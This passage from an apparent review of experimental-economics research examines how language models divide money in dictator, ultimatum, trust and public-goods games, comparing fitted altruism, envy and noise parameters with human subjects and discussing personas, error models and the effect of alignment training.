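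Other results fit this reading. Manning and Horton also found that the Myers-Briggs personas failed to carry over between games. Leng and Yuan drew personas from the participants in a human experiment and found that descriptions of a strategy, such as trying to maximize one's own payoff, significantly changed the models' choices. The demographic and biographical personas in the Federal Reserve study explained little of the variation in offers for six of seven models.

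Neither kind of persona shows how much a model's preferences vary by default. Without a persona, each model Horton and colleagues tested followed a fairly consistent pattern. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for a trust game, in which Bard, ChatGPT-4 and Claude sent amounts close to the human average but varied considerably less than people did.

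In a persona mixture, the variation in choices comes from the researcher, who writes the types and sets their proportions to match human data. The fitted weights are similar across models because they describe the same students in Barcelona and Berkeley, whichever model acts out the types. Llama was more selfish than the other three models when it had no persona, yet the share of selfish personas needed to match the human subjects was 0.51 for Llama and between 0.53 and 0.56 for the others.

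## Separating preferences from mistakes: two studies of late 2026

Suppose a selfish dictator loses concentration in 30 percent of rounds and gives a random amount between $0 and $100. She gives $15 on average, the same as a second dictator who deliberately gives $15 every time. An analyst who ignores errors and fits CES utility with r = 1/2 to that average would assign both a payoff weight b of 0.70, although the first dictator's true b is 1.

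A researcher can tell the two apart by looking at individual gifts, since the selfish dictator usually gives nothing and occasionally gives $80. Changing the price of giving also separates them. If the recipient gets three dollars for every dollar given, a person with b = 0.70 raises her gift to about $35, while the selfish dictator's average stays at $15. To use this information, the researcher has to fit a model with separate parameters for errors.

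Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate errors and preferences together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* fits preferences to each agent separately but fixes the amount of noise in advance, which affects its main comparison with people.

### Precision and lapses

Abels and colleagues use this utility function:

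U = M·[(1 − A)·own + A·other] − E·|own − other| + G·environment

M is the weight on money, A is the share of that weight that goes to the other player, and E is the weight on equality, which is negative for someone who likes large gaps. G is the weight on an environmental outcome, such as the state of a shared resource. M, G and the size of E add up to 1.

On the common scale, the weight on the other player's payoff is A + E/M when the chooser is ahead and A − E/M when she is behind. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, the guilt parameter β is A + E/M and the envy parameter α is E/M − A. Because A cannot be negative, β can never be smaller than α. Fehr and Schmidt assume almost the opposite, that β is never larger than α. The formula also cannot describe the average person in the human meta-analysis, whose α of 0.469 exceeds her β of 0.331. It would have to allow negative values of A before anyone could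 use it to compare models with people.

The choice rule allows two kinds of error. For a menu of n options, the probability of choosing one of them is

P = (1 − ε)·(softmax probability) + ε/n

The precision of the softmax part is 1/τ, so high precision means little noise. The lapse rate ε is the share of choices made at random, regardless of the payoffs.

τ and the lapse rate describe different kinds of mistakes. Under the softmax rule alone, a selfish chooser with τ = 10 who can keep $100 or give it all away gives it away about once in 22,000 choices. If she does so once in 50, matching that rate with the softmax rule alone requires raising τ to about 26, which also predicts many more errors in close decisions. Adding a lapse rate of 4 percent gives the same rate with τ still at 10.

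Making the weights add up to 1 fixes the units of utility. Otherwise, multiplying every weight by some number and dividing the precision by the same number would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. This constraint doesn't solve the problem in the Federal Reserve study, where fixed-total dictator games could not separate guilt from noise. To separate them, Abels and colleagues rely on varied payoffs and repeated questions. They also use a prior that favors small errors. The prior's scale for τ is half a token, and at that value a selfish chooser picks 10 tokens over 9 about 88 percent of the time.

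They do not report the fitted precision and lapse rates, so it is unclear how much of the models' behaviour they attribute to error.

### Generous in menus, selfish in games

The study tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Each model answered 220 menus from 15 tests, ten of them established in research on people. In 165 of the menus, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. These included the two-option dictator choices of Bruhin and colleagues and budget lines like those of Fisman and colleagues. In most of the others, the model weighed its own tokens against an environmental cause.

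The same models then played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and both players received 10 tokens per round. In a public-goods game, each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In a collective-risk game, the players could lose part of what they kept unless their joint contributions reached a threshold. In a resource game, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

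Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times to see how consistent each model was. Because a shortsighted player can look selfish, the fits to the games also include parameters for discounting the future, planning only one round ahead and repeating the previous action.

Without a persona, the models' estimated preferences depended heavily on the setting:

| Estimate | Menus | Games |
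|---|---|---|
| Share of the money weight on the other player (A) | about 0.5 | close to 0 |
| Equality weight (E) | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Environmental weight (G) | high | lower, and close to 0 in the resource game |
| Implied payoff weight (b) | about 0.5 | close to 1 |

The menu result agrees with the even weighting that Mei and colleagues found for ChatGPT, while the game result is close to pure selfishness. This difference greatly affects play. If each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 per token. With A = 0.5, the partner's gain counts for 0.40 and the player's loss for 0.20, so the player contributes all 10 tokens, whereas a player with A = 0 contributes none.

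Limited planning might explain why the models looked selfish in the games. To rule this out, Abels and colleagues used the preferences and error rates fitted to the menus to predict play in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they kept their own payoffs high and left their partner with little.

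A defect in the estimator is also an unlikely explanation. The study gave the models 24 personas with explicit instructions about what to value. The average A estimated from the games was 0.929 when the persona valued only the other player's money for its own sake, and 0.052 when it valued only its own. The games can therefore be used to measure altruism when a model acts on it.

The remaining difference is in how the models respond to the two settings. The recipient in a menu is passive, while the partner in a game follows a rule that the model can read, and a model might treat such a partner as part of the mechanism. The word problems also differ, and the study used only one description of each game and had no human control group. In the meta-analysis, people's guilt parameter is also lower on average in strategic games (0.23) than in individual choices (0.37), but that drop is much smaller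 than the models' fall from about 0.5 to nearly 0.

### What the menus do predict

The menus were more informative when the models were given personas. For Gemma and Qwen, altruism estimated from the menus correlated strongly across personas with altruism estimated from each game. So the menu estimates ranked the personas fairly well by altruism, even though they gave the wrong level for a model without a persona. Menu estimates of the money and environmental weights carried over less well to the games, and estimates from another game were usually a better guide.

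The personas' exact weights were harder to recover than their broad priorities. Personas meant to give money a weight of 1/3 had an average estimated weight of 0.471 in the games, and those meant to give it 1/2 averaged 0.484. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the resource game. Estimates near an extreme are therefore more trustworthy than small differences in the middle of the scale.

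Allowing for errors improved the prediction of new choices. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because a model that practically rules out errors assigns a tiny probability to any unexpected choice, which sharply lowers its score. In a more informative comparison, Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at the values the persona called for and refitted all the error parameters. This version still predicted new choices less well than the one that estimated both preferences and errors, so the departures from the instructions were not just noise of the kinds the model allows. Separating preferences from errors still depends on the assumed formulas, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them jointly does not guarantee a unique answer.

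### A partner weight for each agent

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* also seems to contradict the view that models are generous. It estimates an average partner weight of 0.34 for 764 people but only 0.21 for 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B with a persona. The human data come from an earlier experiment with the same task.

A player chooses one of nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location L is worth L² points, from 1 to 81, but a player who is attacked loses 10 points, and attacks are more likely closer to the predator. Players have to learn the risk from experience. They play 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. With a partner, each player predicts the other's choice before choosing. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices, and both players receive the same payoff.

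The study fits four parameters to each agent's 180 choices. Three describe the agent's attitude to risk, its learning rate, and how far it generalizes from one location to others. The fourth is the partner weight w, which enters the value of a location like this when w is positive:

value = (1 − w)·(own preference for the location) + w·(closeness to the partner's expected location)

A softmax rule with precision 5 then turns the values into choice probabilities. Own preference runs from 0 to 1 and closeness is at most 1, so the same precision applies to every agent and every person.

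With w = 0, the player ignores her partner, and with w = 1 she tries to match her partner's choice. With a negative w, she shifts her choice away from her partner's. For example, a player who prefers location 5 and expects her partner to choose 7 can choose 3, which brings the midpoint back to 5. A player who cares only about reaching her favourite location should therefore have a w of −1, so a player with a w of 0 is less assertive than a purely self-interested one.

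The partner weight w can measure how far a player accommodates the partner's taste for risk, but not how much the player values the partner's money. Both players always receive the same payoff m, so b·own + (1 − b)·other equals m for every b. Selfish and altruistic players would therefore rank all outcomes identically, and the task cannot be used to estimate b, envy or guilt. The average human partner weight of 0.34 is close to the human weight of about 0.33 on a poorer player's money, but this is a coincidence.

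### Spread, limits and pairings

Individual values of w vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the agents and 0.41 for the people on a scale from −1 to 1. About 42 percent of the agents have a w of zero or less, compared with 22 percent of the people. The model with a partner weight fits better than two rival models for 68 percent of the people but only 53 percent of the agents.

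Other parameters often reach the limit of their permitted range. The risk parameter is at its ceiling for 29 percent of agents and 5 percent of people, and the learning rate is at its ceiling for 32 percent of agents and 21 percent of people. In these cases the best value may lie outside the range, and the remaining parameters, including w, can shift to compensate.

The agents' average also depends on who played with whom. The researchers used three personas, called risky, neutral and averse, and formed four kinds of pairs, with 100 pairs of each kind. In the table, the initial gap is the distance between the two players' average locations when they played alone.

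| Players | Median initial gap | Mean partner weight w | Standard deviation of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky with risky | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Averse with neutral | 1.57 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Risky with neutral | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Risky with averse | 4.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| All agents | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| People | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The people's initial gap is closest to that of the averse-neutral pairs, whose partner weight is slightly above the human average. The agents' overall partner weight is lower mostly because of pairs with a risky player and a much more cautious one, which the researchers deliberately created in equal numbers. With a different mix of pairs, the agents could have matched the people.

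Fixing the noise may have contributed to the pattern. For a risk-neutral player who still has the model's initial beliefs about danger, the best location is 6. Her preference declines only gently on either side of it, so with w = 0 the model predicts that she chooses 6 just 36 percent of the time. If she expects her partner to choose 6 too, w = 1 raises this to 75 percent, because closeness declines more steeply. If she in fact chose 6 every time and ignored her partner, a high w would still fit her choices best, because the model has no precision parameter to account for her consistency.

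This problem is worst when partners want the same thing, and the two pairings with the smallest gaps have the highest weights and the widest spread. That is only suggestive, since agents may also find it easier to accommodate a partner whose preferences are already close to their own. Consistency clearly differs between people and agents. The published fit statistics imply that the model gives a typical choice a probability of roughly 18 percent for people and 33 percent for agents, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Estimating the precision for each agent would show how much of w remains after accounting for differences in consistency.

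The weight has some meaning, because agents with a higher w converged more closely with their partners. In raw distance, agents moved further overall than people did. Cautious agents moved about 0.67 locations towards their partner and bold ones 0.36, compared with 0.34 and 0.54 for cautious and bold people. But the agents started further apart, so they closed a somewhat smaller share of the gap. Cautious agents also had a selfish reason to move, since going further out usually earned them more.

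### What the personas contribute

The researchers used personas because Llama agents without them varied only about half as much as people in risk attitude. They told agents with the risky persona that risk-taking is generally worthwhile and that they lean toward the bolder option. The persona text came first in every prompt, including those in the rounds with a partner, and no persona included anything about compromise. An agent that keeps choosing distant locations may therefore be following its instructions, so its low w is weak evidence about how Llama treats partners by default.

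The model followed such instructions very literally. Two personas that described avoiding risk made every agent stay at location 1 in every round, so the researchers dropped them. The persona they call "averse" tells the agent to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. They named it for the cautious choices agents made when given that persona.

The low partner weight therefore does not contradict the evidence that chat models give away more money than people do, because it concerns a different kind of accommodation, in one model, under instructions that conflict with it. The study by Abels and colleagues is a more direct challenge to that evidence, because its utility function does include the partner's money and its models had no persona when they favoured themselves in the games.

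### Reading the scores behind an answer

Abels and colleagues infer noise from choices, but for some answers a researcher can observe it directly. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model must answer with a single letter, A or B, its choice rule is therefore exactly a softmax, with the sampling temperature as τ. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the scores can then serve as utilities. Researchers can read an open-weight model's scores from a single run, so they don't need to estimate choice probabilities from hundreds of repeated answers.

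They applied this to choices between investments with different risks and returns, using twelve models. For the five proprietary models, they relied mainly on repeated answers. All twelve consistently preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, but the scores also changed with features that should not matter. When both options were identical, GPT-4o favoured one label over the other more than 99 percent of the time on average, while Llama 3.1 8B was much closer to even. Adding a third option worse than both others also changed the odds between those two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average index corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in those odds.

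Buchanan and Foster correct for order by presenting each menu twice, with the options swapped the second time. If option X leads by 2 points when listed first and trails by 1 when listed second, its advantage from content alone is the average of the two results, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points. The other 1.5 points of its lead when listed first come from its position.

They did not test choices about other people's money, but the same shifts would bias a social-preference fit. Suppose a model with τ = 10 chooses between $100 for itself with nothing for the other player and $50 each, and being listed first adds 10 units of utility to an option. A researcher who always lists the equal split first, and sees the model choose it half the time, would estimate the guilt parameter β at 0.5 when its true value is 0.4. If the equal split were always listed second, the same result would mean a true value of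 0.6.

Randomizing the order of the options removes this bias on average but makes the model's choices look noisier than they are. If content favours an option by 2 points and position adds or subtracts 3, the model chooses that option 99 percent of the time in one order and 27 percent in the other. The average is 63 percent, the rate expected from a model with no position bias but only about a quarter of the precision. A fit without a term for position would treat the difference between orders as noise, although the model's behaviour in each order is quite regular.

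The effect of irrelevant options casts doubt on pooling different kinds of menu. Abels and colleagues fit one precision and one lapse rate to menus of 2 to 11 options. The softmax rule assumes that the odds of choosing one split over another do not depend on the other options on the menu. If that assumption fails for money as it does for investments, preferences fitted to pairs of splits could predict choices from longer menus poorly.

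Reading the scores also works only when the model answers at once. If it reasons first, the score of the final letter depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs. The scores from a single run would then make the model look more certain than it is, so the researcher would again need many repeated answers to measure the noise.

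## Whether the models collapse onto one prosocial type

Many chat models give away more money than people do, and some give the same amount every time. The claim that they have collapsed onto one narrow prosocial type combines three claims: a single model's answers vary little, different models resemble each other, and models are more generous than people. Each can be true without the others. Suppose ten models each always gave a different amount, from $0 to $90 in steps of $10. No model's answers would vary, and the average gift of $45 would be well above the $25.68 that students gave in the classroom data, but the models would differ greatly from each other.

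### One model is not a population

When each of 100 students makes one choice, their gifts differ for two reasons. Some students are more generous than others, and each student might have chosen differently on another day. In terms of variance,

total variance = variance between people's averages + average variance within a person

Fifty fresh conversations with one model estimate only the variation within a single respondent, whereas the spread in a human sample also includes differences between people. If half of a class always gives nothing and the other half always gives $50, the standard deviation across the class is $25, but each student's own standard deviation is zero. A model that gives $50 every time also has a standard deviation of zero, so it is no more rigid than any of these students.

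The same confusion can make a model look too human. A model that gives nothing in half of its conversations and $50 in the rest has the same distribution of gifts as the class. But the class's spread comes from stable differences between students, so a student's first gift perfectly predicts her second, whereas the model's gift in one fresh conversation doesn't help predict its gift in the next.

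A fair test would compare repeated answers from one model with repeated answers from the same people. It would also compare differences between models with differences between people, using one set of weights per model. The second comparison is hard to do well because there are few models, and they are not independent draws, since a handful of developers train them on overlapping text.

Variation could also be measured across users, since one model may advise millions of people. Researchers could collect real users' prompts and measure how much the recommended splits vary. Small details in a prompt can change a model's decisions. When Polachek and colleagues told each of ten models that it already owned 493 rupees, nine made lower ultimatum offers, though three of the reductions were very small. Prior wealth had no significant effect on people in the Indian experiment they copied. In *When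 Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, giving a model an occupation significantly changed its average decision in 48 percent of tests, and giving it a gender, age, education level or ethnicity did so in 26 percent. These percentages don't measure the size of the changes, and personas written by researchers are not a sample of what users type.

### Three types of people

Bruhin and colleagues provide the most useful human baseline because they tested the same people twice. In February and again in May 2010, 174 students in Zurich made the same 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In 39 choices, the stranger was passive, and the chooser stayed ahead, stayed behind or could switch between the two, at many prices of giving. In the other 78, the stranger had first done the chooser a favour or a disservice. Three randomly drawn decisions counted for real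 money. The researchers dropped 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent to fit, which left 160.

They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates each type's weights and share from the data. If type k has share π(k), the probability of one student's choices is

π(1)·P(choices | type 1) + π(2)·P(choices | type 2) + π(3)·P(choices | type 3)

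The estimation finds the shares, weights and noise levels that make all the students' choices most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a student belongs to each type. For example, two types might have shares of 40 and 50 percent. If a student's choices are 100 times as likely under the first type as under the second, and practically impossible under the third, she belongs to the first with a probability of (40 × 100)/(40 × 100 + 50 × 1), or about 99 percent. Almost every student fell this clearly into one type.

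The table shows the results converted to the common scale. Each cell gives the February estimate, then the May estimate. The noise τ is in points, and 100 points were worth one Swiss franc.

| Type | Share of students | Weight on other when ahead | Weight on other when behind | Noise τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41%, 36% | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.16, 0.19 | 56, 53 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.06 | 31, 20 |
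| Behindness averse | 12%, 10% | −0.15, −0.05 | −0.44, −0.33 | 125, 67 |
| One set of weights for everyone | 100% | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.10 | 63, 53 |

In February, strong altruists would pay 86 cents to raise a poorer player's payoff by a dollar, and moderate altruists would pay 15 cents. Bruhin and colleagues report that the behindness-averse students would pay 78 cents to reduce a richer player's payoff by a dollar, but that figure contains the same error as the one in the human meta-analysis. These students put a weight of −0.44 on a richer player's payoff, so the utility function implies 0.44/1.44, or about 30 cents. The weight they put on a poorer player's payoff is not clearly different from zero.

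No purely selfish type appeared. Earlier studies that reported many selfish subjects often defined the types in advance and offered few chances to help others at very low cost, so they may have counted moderate altruists as selfish. The types may be specific to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 Germans in which about two thirds disliked inequality both when they were ahead and when they were behind, unlike any of the three Zurich types.

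Between the February and May sessions, 121 of the 160 students (76 percent) kept their type. If the types in the two sessions were unrelated, about 41 percent would have kept theirs. The differences between people are therefore fairly stable, although only 9 of the 19 behindness-averse students stayed in that group.

A student's type also predicts behaviour in other games about as well as weights fitted to that student. In ten trust games, demographic and personality measures explained only 5.9 percent of the variance in whether students repaid trust. Adding predictions based on type raised this to 34.9 percent, while adding predictions from individually fitted weights raised it to 34.3 percent. The weak predictive power of demographic and personality measures helps explain why demographic personas reproduce so little of the variation among people.

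*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* recommends treating a chat model as the counterpart of a representative individual. In the Zurich data, that individual has the weights in the last row of the table and never willingly pays to hurt anyone, although up to a fifth of students did so in some choices. Comparing a model with this average person can show whether the model is unusually generous, but not whether models vary less than people do, because averaging has already removed the variation among people.

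### How much one model's answers vary

In the same paper, four models played games from the classroom study 100 times each, at their developers' default sampling temperatures. The paper's measure of variation is the standard deviation of the answers in each role divided by the width of the permitted range, averaged over five roles, one of which measures attitudes to risk. A value of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of $5 in a $100 game.

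| Chooser | Average spread | Default sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.231 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o's answers varied little even though it had the highest temperature, so low temperature can't explain low variation in general. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied almost as much as those of the whole student population. The paper attributes this to heterogeneity in the model's preferences. Noise is a simpler explanation, because the 100 answers came from one system in separate conversations. It also fits the results of a separate budget-set task, where Llama's choices were less consistent than GPT-4o's or DeepSeek-V3's.

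Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 versions of GPT, Llama, Gemini, Claude and Mistral models, all available in July 2024. They collected 50 valid answers per role and compared them with the students' choices. The leading model in each family typically concentrated its answers on one or two common human choices. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. A later version of GPT-4 gave less varied answers than earlier versions in every game except the one about risk.

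Xie and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in the answers that would turn one distribution into the other. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came closest to the students, probably because its choices were relatively diverse, but it was still far from them.

A large distance from the population is normal for a single person too. In the dictator game, the students give $25.68 on average, so a model that always gives $50 is at least $24.32 away from them. A student who always gave nothing would be slightly further away, at $25.68. The measure therefore shows that neither one model nor one consistent student can represent a whole class.

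Some models may nevertheless vary less in their choices than a single person does. If a strong altruist with the February weights is ahead and can give up 100 points so that the other player gains 100, she is close to indifferent, and the fitted noise implies that she would give the points 47 percent of the time. A moderate altruist would do so 9 percent of the time. These rates probably overstate how inconsistent an individual is, because each type's noise also includes differences among the people within it. Still, the trade is also one for one in an ordinary dictator game, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave exactly half every time. Asking people and models to repeat the same set of choices would show whether the models vary less.

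### How far models differ from one another

The similarity between models is clearest in the dictator game. The five leading models that Xie and colleagues tested mostly gave $50, so their pooled answers would still form one large spike at half. The next table shows the payoff weights b from the logit fits, which use CES utility with r = 1/2.

| Role | Students | Five leading models |
|---|---|---|
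| Dictator | 0.658 | 0.498 to 0.501 |
| Trust, investor | 0.570 | 0.563 to 0.564 |
| Trust, banker | 0.475 | 0.368 to 0.435 |
| Public goods | 0.518 | 0.448 to 0.489, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.621 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 0.563 | 0.557 to 0.562 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 1.000 | 1.000, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.503 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 1.000 | 1.000, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.635 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the chatbots are generally less selfish than the students. But their fits use a fixed noise level, as the original classroom study did, and this again hides large differences in behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated 60 percent of the time and three other models always cooperated, yet the four models' weights differ by only 0.005.

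Gemini also fits poorly with the idea of a single type. It put more weight on its own payoff than the students did in the public-goods game, and less in the dictator game. As ultimatum proposer, it often offered between $90 and $99 of the $100, which Xie and colleagues interpret as altruism. In the later experiment by Polachek and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered an average of 2 percent. A fixed concern for the partner can't explain both results. The wording was very different, but the model may also have misread the first task and stated the proposer's share instead of the offer.

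The ultimatum game offers reported by Polachek and colleagues are strong evidence that the models do not share one level of generosity. At stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, the range with human data, four of the ten models consistently offered a larger share than the Indian participants and two consistently offered a smaller share. The other four offered a larger share at some stakes and a smaller share at others. People offered 19 percent on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38, Sonnet 4.5 37, GPT-4o 34, GPT-3.5 Turbo 28, GPT-4 23, Opus 4.1 20, Kimi K1.5 6, DeepSeek-R1 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2. The average across models is about 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

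The instructions may have created part of this spread. To encourage low offers, they state that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should make the smallest offer. Models that took this as advice would offer almost nothing, while models that usually divide money evenly would still offer nearly half, so the differences between models could reflect how closely they followed the hint. The Indian experiment also had no dictator game, so it can't show whether the models give more than people when rejection is impossible.

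Prompt wording can also make models look alike. Gu's five consumer chatbots, which received no hint to offer little, all made average offers between 30 and 47 percent. In the Federal Reserve study, most models gave about half as Player A but differed widely when advising someone who wanted as many points as possible. Models agree most when the prompt simply describes a division of money and gives no goal.

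In the four-model comparison, models that were generous in one game were not always generous in the others. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B gave more than students did in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than students as the proposer in the ultimatum game. In the public-goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than students and Qwen contributed less. A single payoff weight would be hard to fit to Qwen's behavior across the three games, and harder to fit to all four models.

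### The estimates on one scale

Converting the main estimates to weights on the other player's payoff shows how much of their apparent agreement comes from comparable measurements. A dash marks a weight that the study did not estimate or the data cannot determine. "At equality" marks a weight from CES utility that applies when the two payoffs are equal.

| Study and year | Models | Task | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Human benchmark (ahead; behind) | Main identification problem |
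|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Budget sets | 0.49 at equality | 0.49 at equality | 0.27; 0.27 at equality | Dividing points in proportion to the stated rates gives similar choices |
| Leng and Yuan, 2023 | Eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models | Menus of two outcomes | — | — | — | Regression ignores the size of payoff differences |
| Mei and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4; GPT-3.5 | Dictator game | 0.50; 0.42 at equality | — | 0.34; — | Curvature and noise fixed in advance |
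| Ross and colleagues, 2024 | Six models | Ultimatum game | — | Mostly closer to 0 than the human value | —; −0.85 | Offers do not reveal guilt |
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | Five leading models | Dictator game | 0.50 at equality | — | 0.34; — | Curvature and noise fixed in advance |
| Corazzini and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-7B | Ultimatum game | — | −0.125 to 0 if it accepts any positive offer | —; −0.6 to −1.0 | Small pools probably inflated the published envy of 0.454 |
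| *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, 2025 | GPT-4o | Dictator gift, ultimatum threshold | Above 0.5 | −0.01 or higher | — | Half may be a focal point |
| Araujo and Uhlig, 2026 | Six models | Ultimatum thresholds | — | −0.002 to −7.1 | —; −0.83 | Averages can hide separate clusters |
| Cook and colleagues, 2026 | Nine open-weight models | Dictator game | Above 0.5 for eight, below 0.5 for one | — | 0.29; — | Guilt and noise are inseparable |
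| Horton and colleagues, 2026 | Four models without personas | Charness-Rabin menus | — | — | 0.42; −0.01 | No weights fitted to the choices |
| Polachek and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Dictator game | Below 0.5 | — | — | A gift of nothing sets only an upper limit |
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Shared risky choices | — | — | — | Both players always receive the same payoff |
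| Abels and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 | Menus | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | — | Result depends on assumed forms of error |
| Abels and colleagues, 2026 | The same three models | Repeated games | Near 0 | Near 0 | — | Partner follows a rule stated in the prompt |

Many values in the column for being ahead are near or above 0.5. In the human data, only the strong altruists come close, with estimates of 0.46 and 0.49, and both confidence intervals include 0.5. If a model's weights really are this high, it belongs near the more generous 40 percent of the Zurich students and within the human range.

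Several of the high values, however, are inferred only from equal splits, which a focal point explains as well as fairness does. Running the same game on more models doesn't distinguish these explanations. The budget-set and menu estimates come from better designs, but each has its own problem, and the menu weights did not carry over to games.

There is much less evidence on how models behave when they are behind, meaning they have less than the other player. Most of the usable values come from the lowest offer a model accepts. GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 of $100 rules out substantial envy, but it doesn't show how much the model would pay to help a richer player. Even strong altruists put a weight of only 0.16 to 0.19 on a richer player's payoff, so a model that really had a weight of 0.5 both when ahead and when behind would be unlike any of the three human types.

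Abels and colleagues included two-option dictator choices from the Zurich experiment among their menus, so it should be possible to place their three models among the human types. One could calculate the probability of each model's choices under each type's published weights, then check whether the models all fall into the same type or outside all three types. Among the students, the individually fitted weight when ahead has a standard deviation of 0.33 in February and 0.25 in May, including estimation error. The table has too few comparable numbers to calculate a standard deviation for the models.

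The newest models in the table are the three open-weight models in the study by Abels and colleagues, each with about 30 billion parameters. No study in the table estimates the weight that the leading proprietary models of 2026 put on another player's payoff. Researchers could do this with the method Buchanan and Foster used to study investment choices by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as long as they varied the total and the price of giving.

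### Is alignment training the cause?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its responses. This second stage, often called alignment training, is a plausible cause of both generosity and lack of variety, because raters may prefer fair answers and the training rewards the answers they prefer.

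All ten models in the study by Polachek and colleagues had received alignment training, yet their average offers differed widely, so this training doesn't push every model to the same level of generosity. It might still reduce the variation within each model, or increase generosity from a lower starting point.

Changes between versions of one model are also weak evidence about the effect of alignment training. Xie and colleagues found a later version of GPT-4 to be more concentrated, but the earlier versions had also received alignment training, and OpenAI may have changed much else between versions. Isolating the effect requires comparing a base model with the chat model made from it.

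*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models on how well they predict people's choices. The data contain 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of play, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They measured accuracy as the correlation between these probabilities and what people did.

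The base model predicted better than its aligned version in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost when both versions received the same prompt, whether in plain text or in the aligned model's chat format, so prompt format does not explain the result. Aligned models did better in simpler settings, winning about four to one in games played once and about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, before any history had built up.

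Shapira and colleagues infer that alignment training shifts a model's predictions towards what people approve of or what theory prescribes, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop in repeated games. Their results fit this account but can't show whether training made the models more generous. In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. For players who want only money, this means defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and giving nothing as a dictator, whereas under a fairness norm they would cooperate and split the money equally. A shift towards "normative" behaviour could therefore raise or lower the amount a model gives.

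Shapira and colleagues measure accuracy with a correlation, which is also unsuited to detecting a lack of variety. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change a correlation. If training compressed all of a model's acceptance probabilities into the range from 45 to 55 percent in this way, the model would lose almost all its variation, but its correlation with human decisions would stay the same. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced the diversity of a model's text, but the same may not be true of how a model divides money.

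To test how chat training changes a model's choices, researchers could give a base model and its chat version the 39 Zurich choices with a passive stranger, presenting the options in both orders. If training makes models more generous, the chat version should have higher fitted weights on the other player's payoff. If it makes answers more uniform, the chat version should have lower noise.

Each conversation should contain a series of choices and be fitted separately. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, so it might act as a selfish person throughout one conversation and a generous one throughout the next. The fitted weights would then vary between conversations much as they do between people. GPT-3.5 showed almost no such variation in its 25-round budget-set runs, where the weight on its own payoff had a standard deviation of 0.019. A similarly small figure for its base model would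 have meant that the uniformity existed before alignment training, while a figure near the 0.203 found among Americans would have pointed to the training as the cause.
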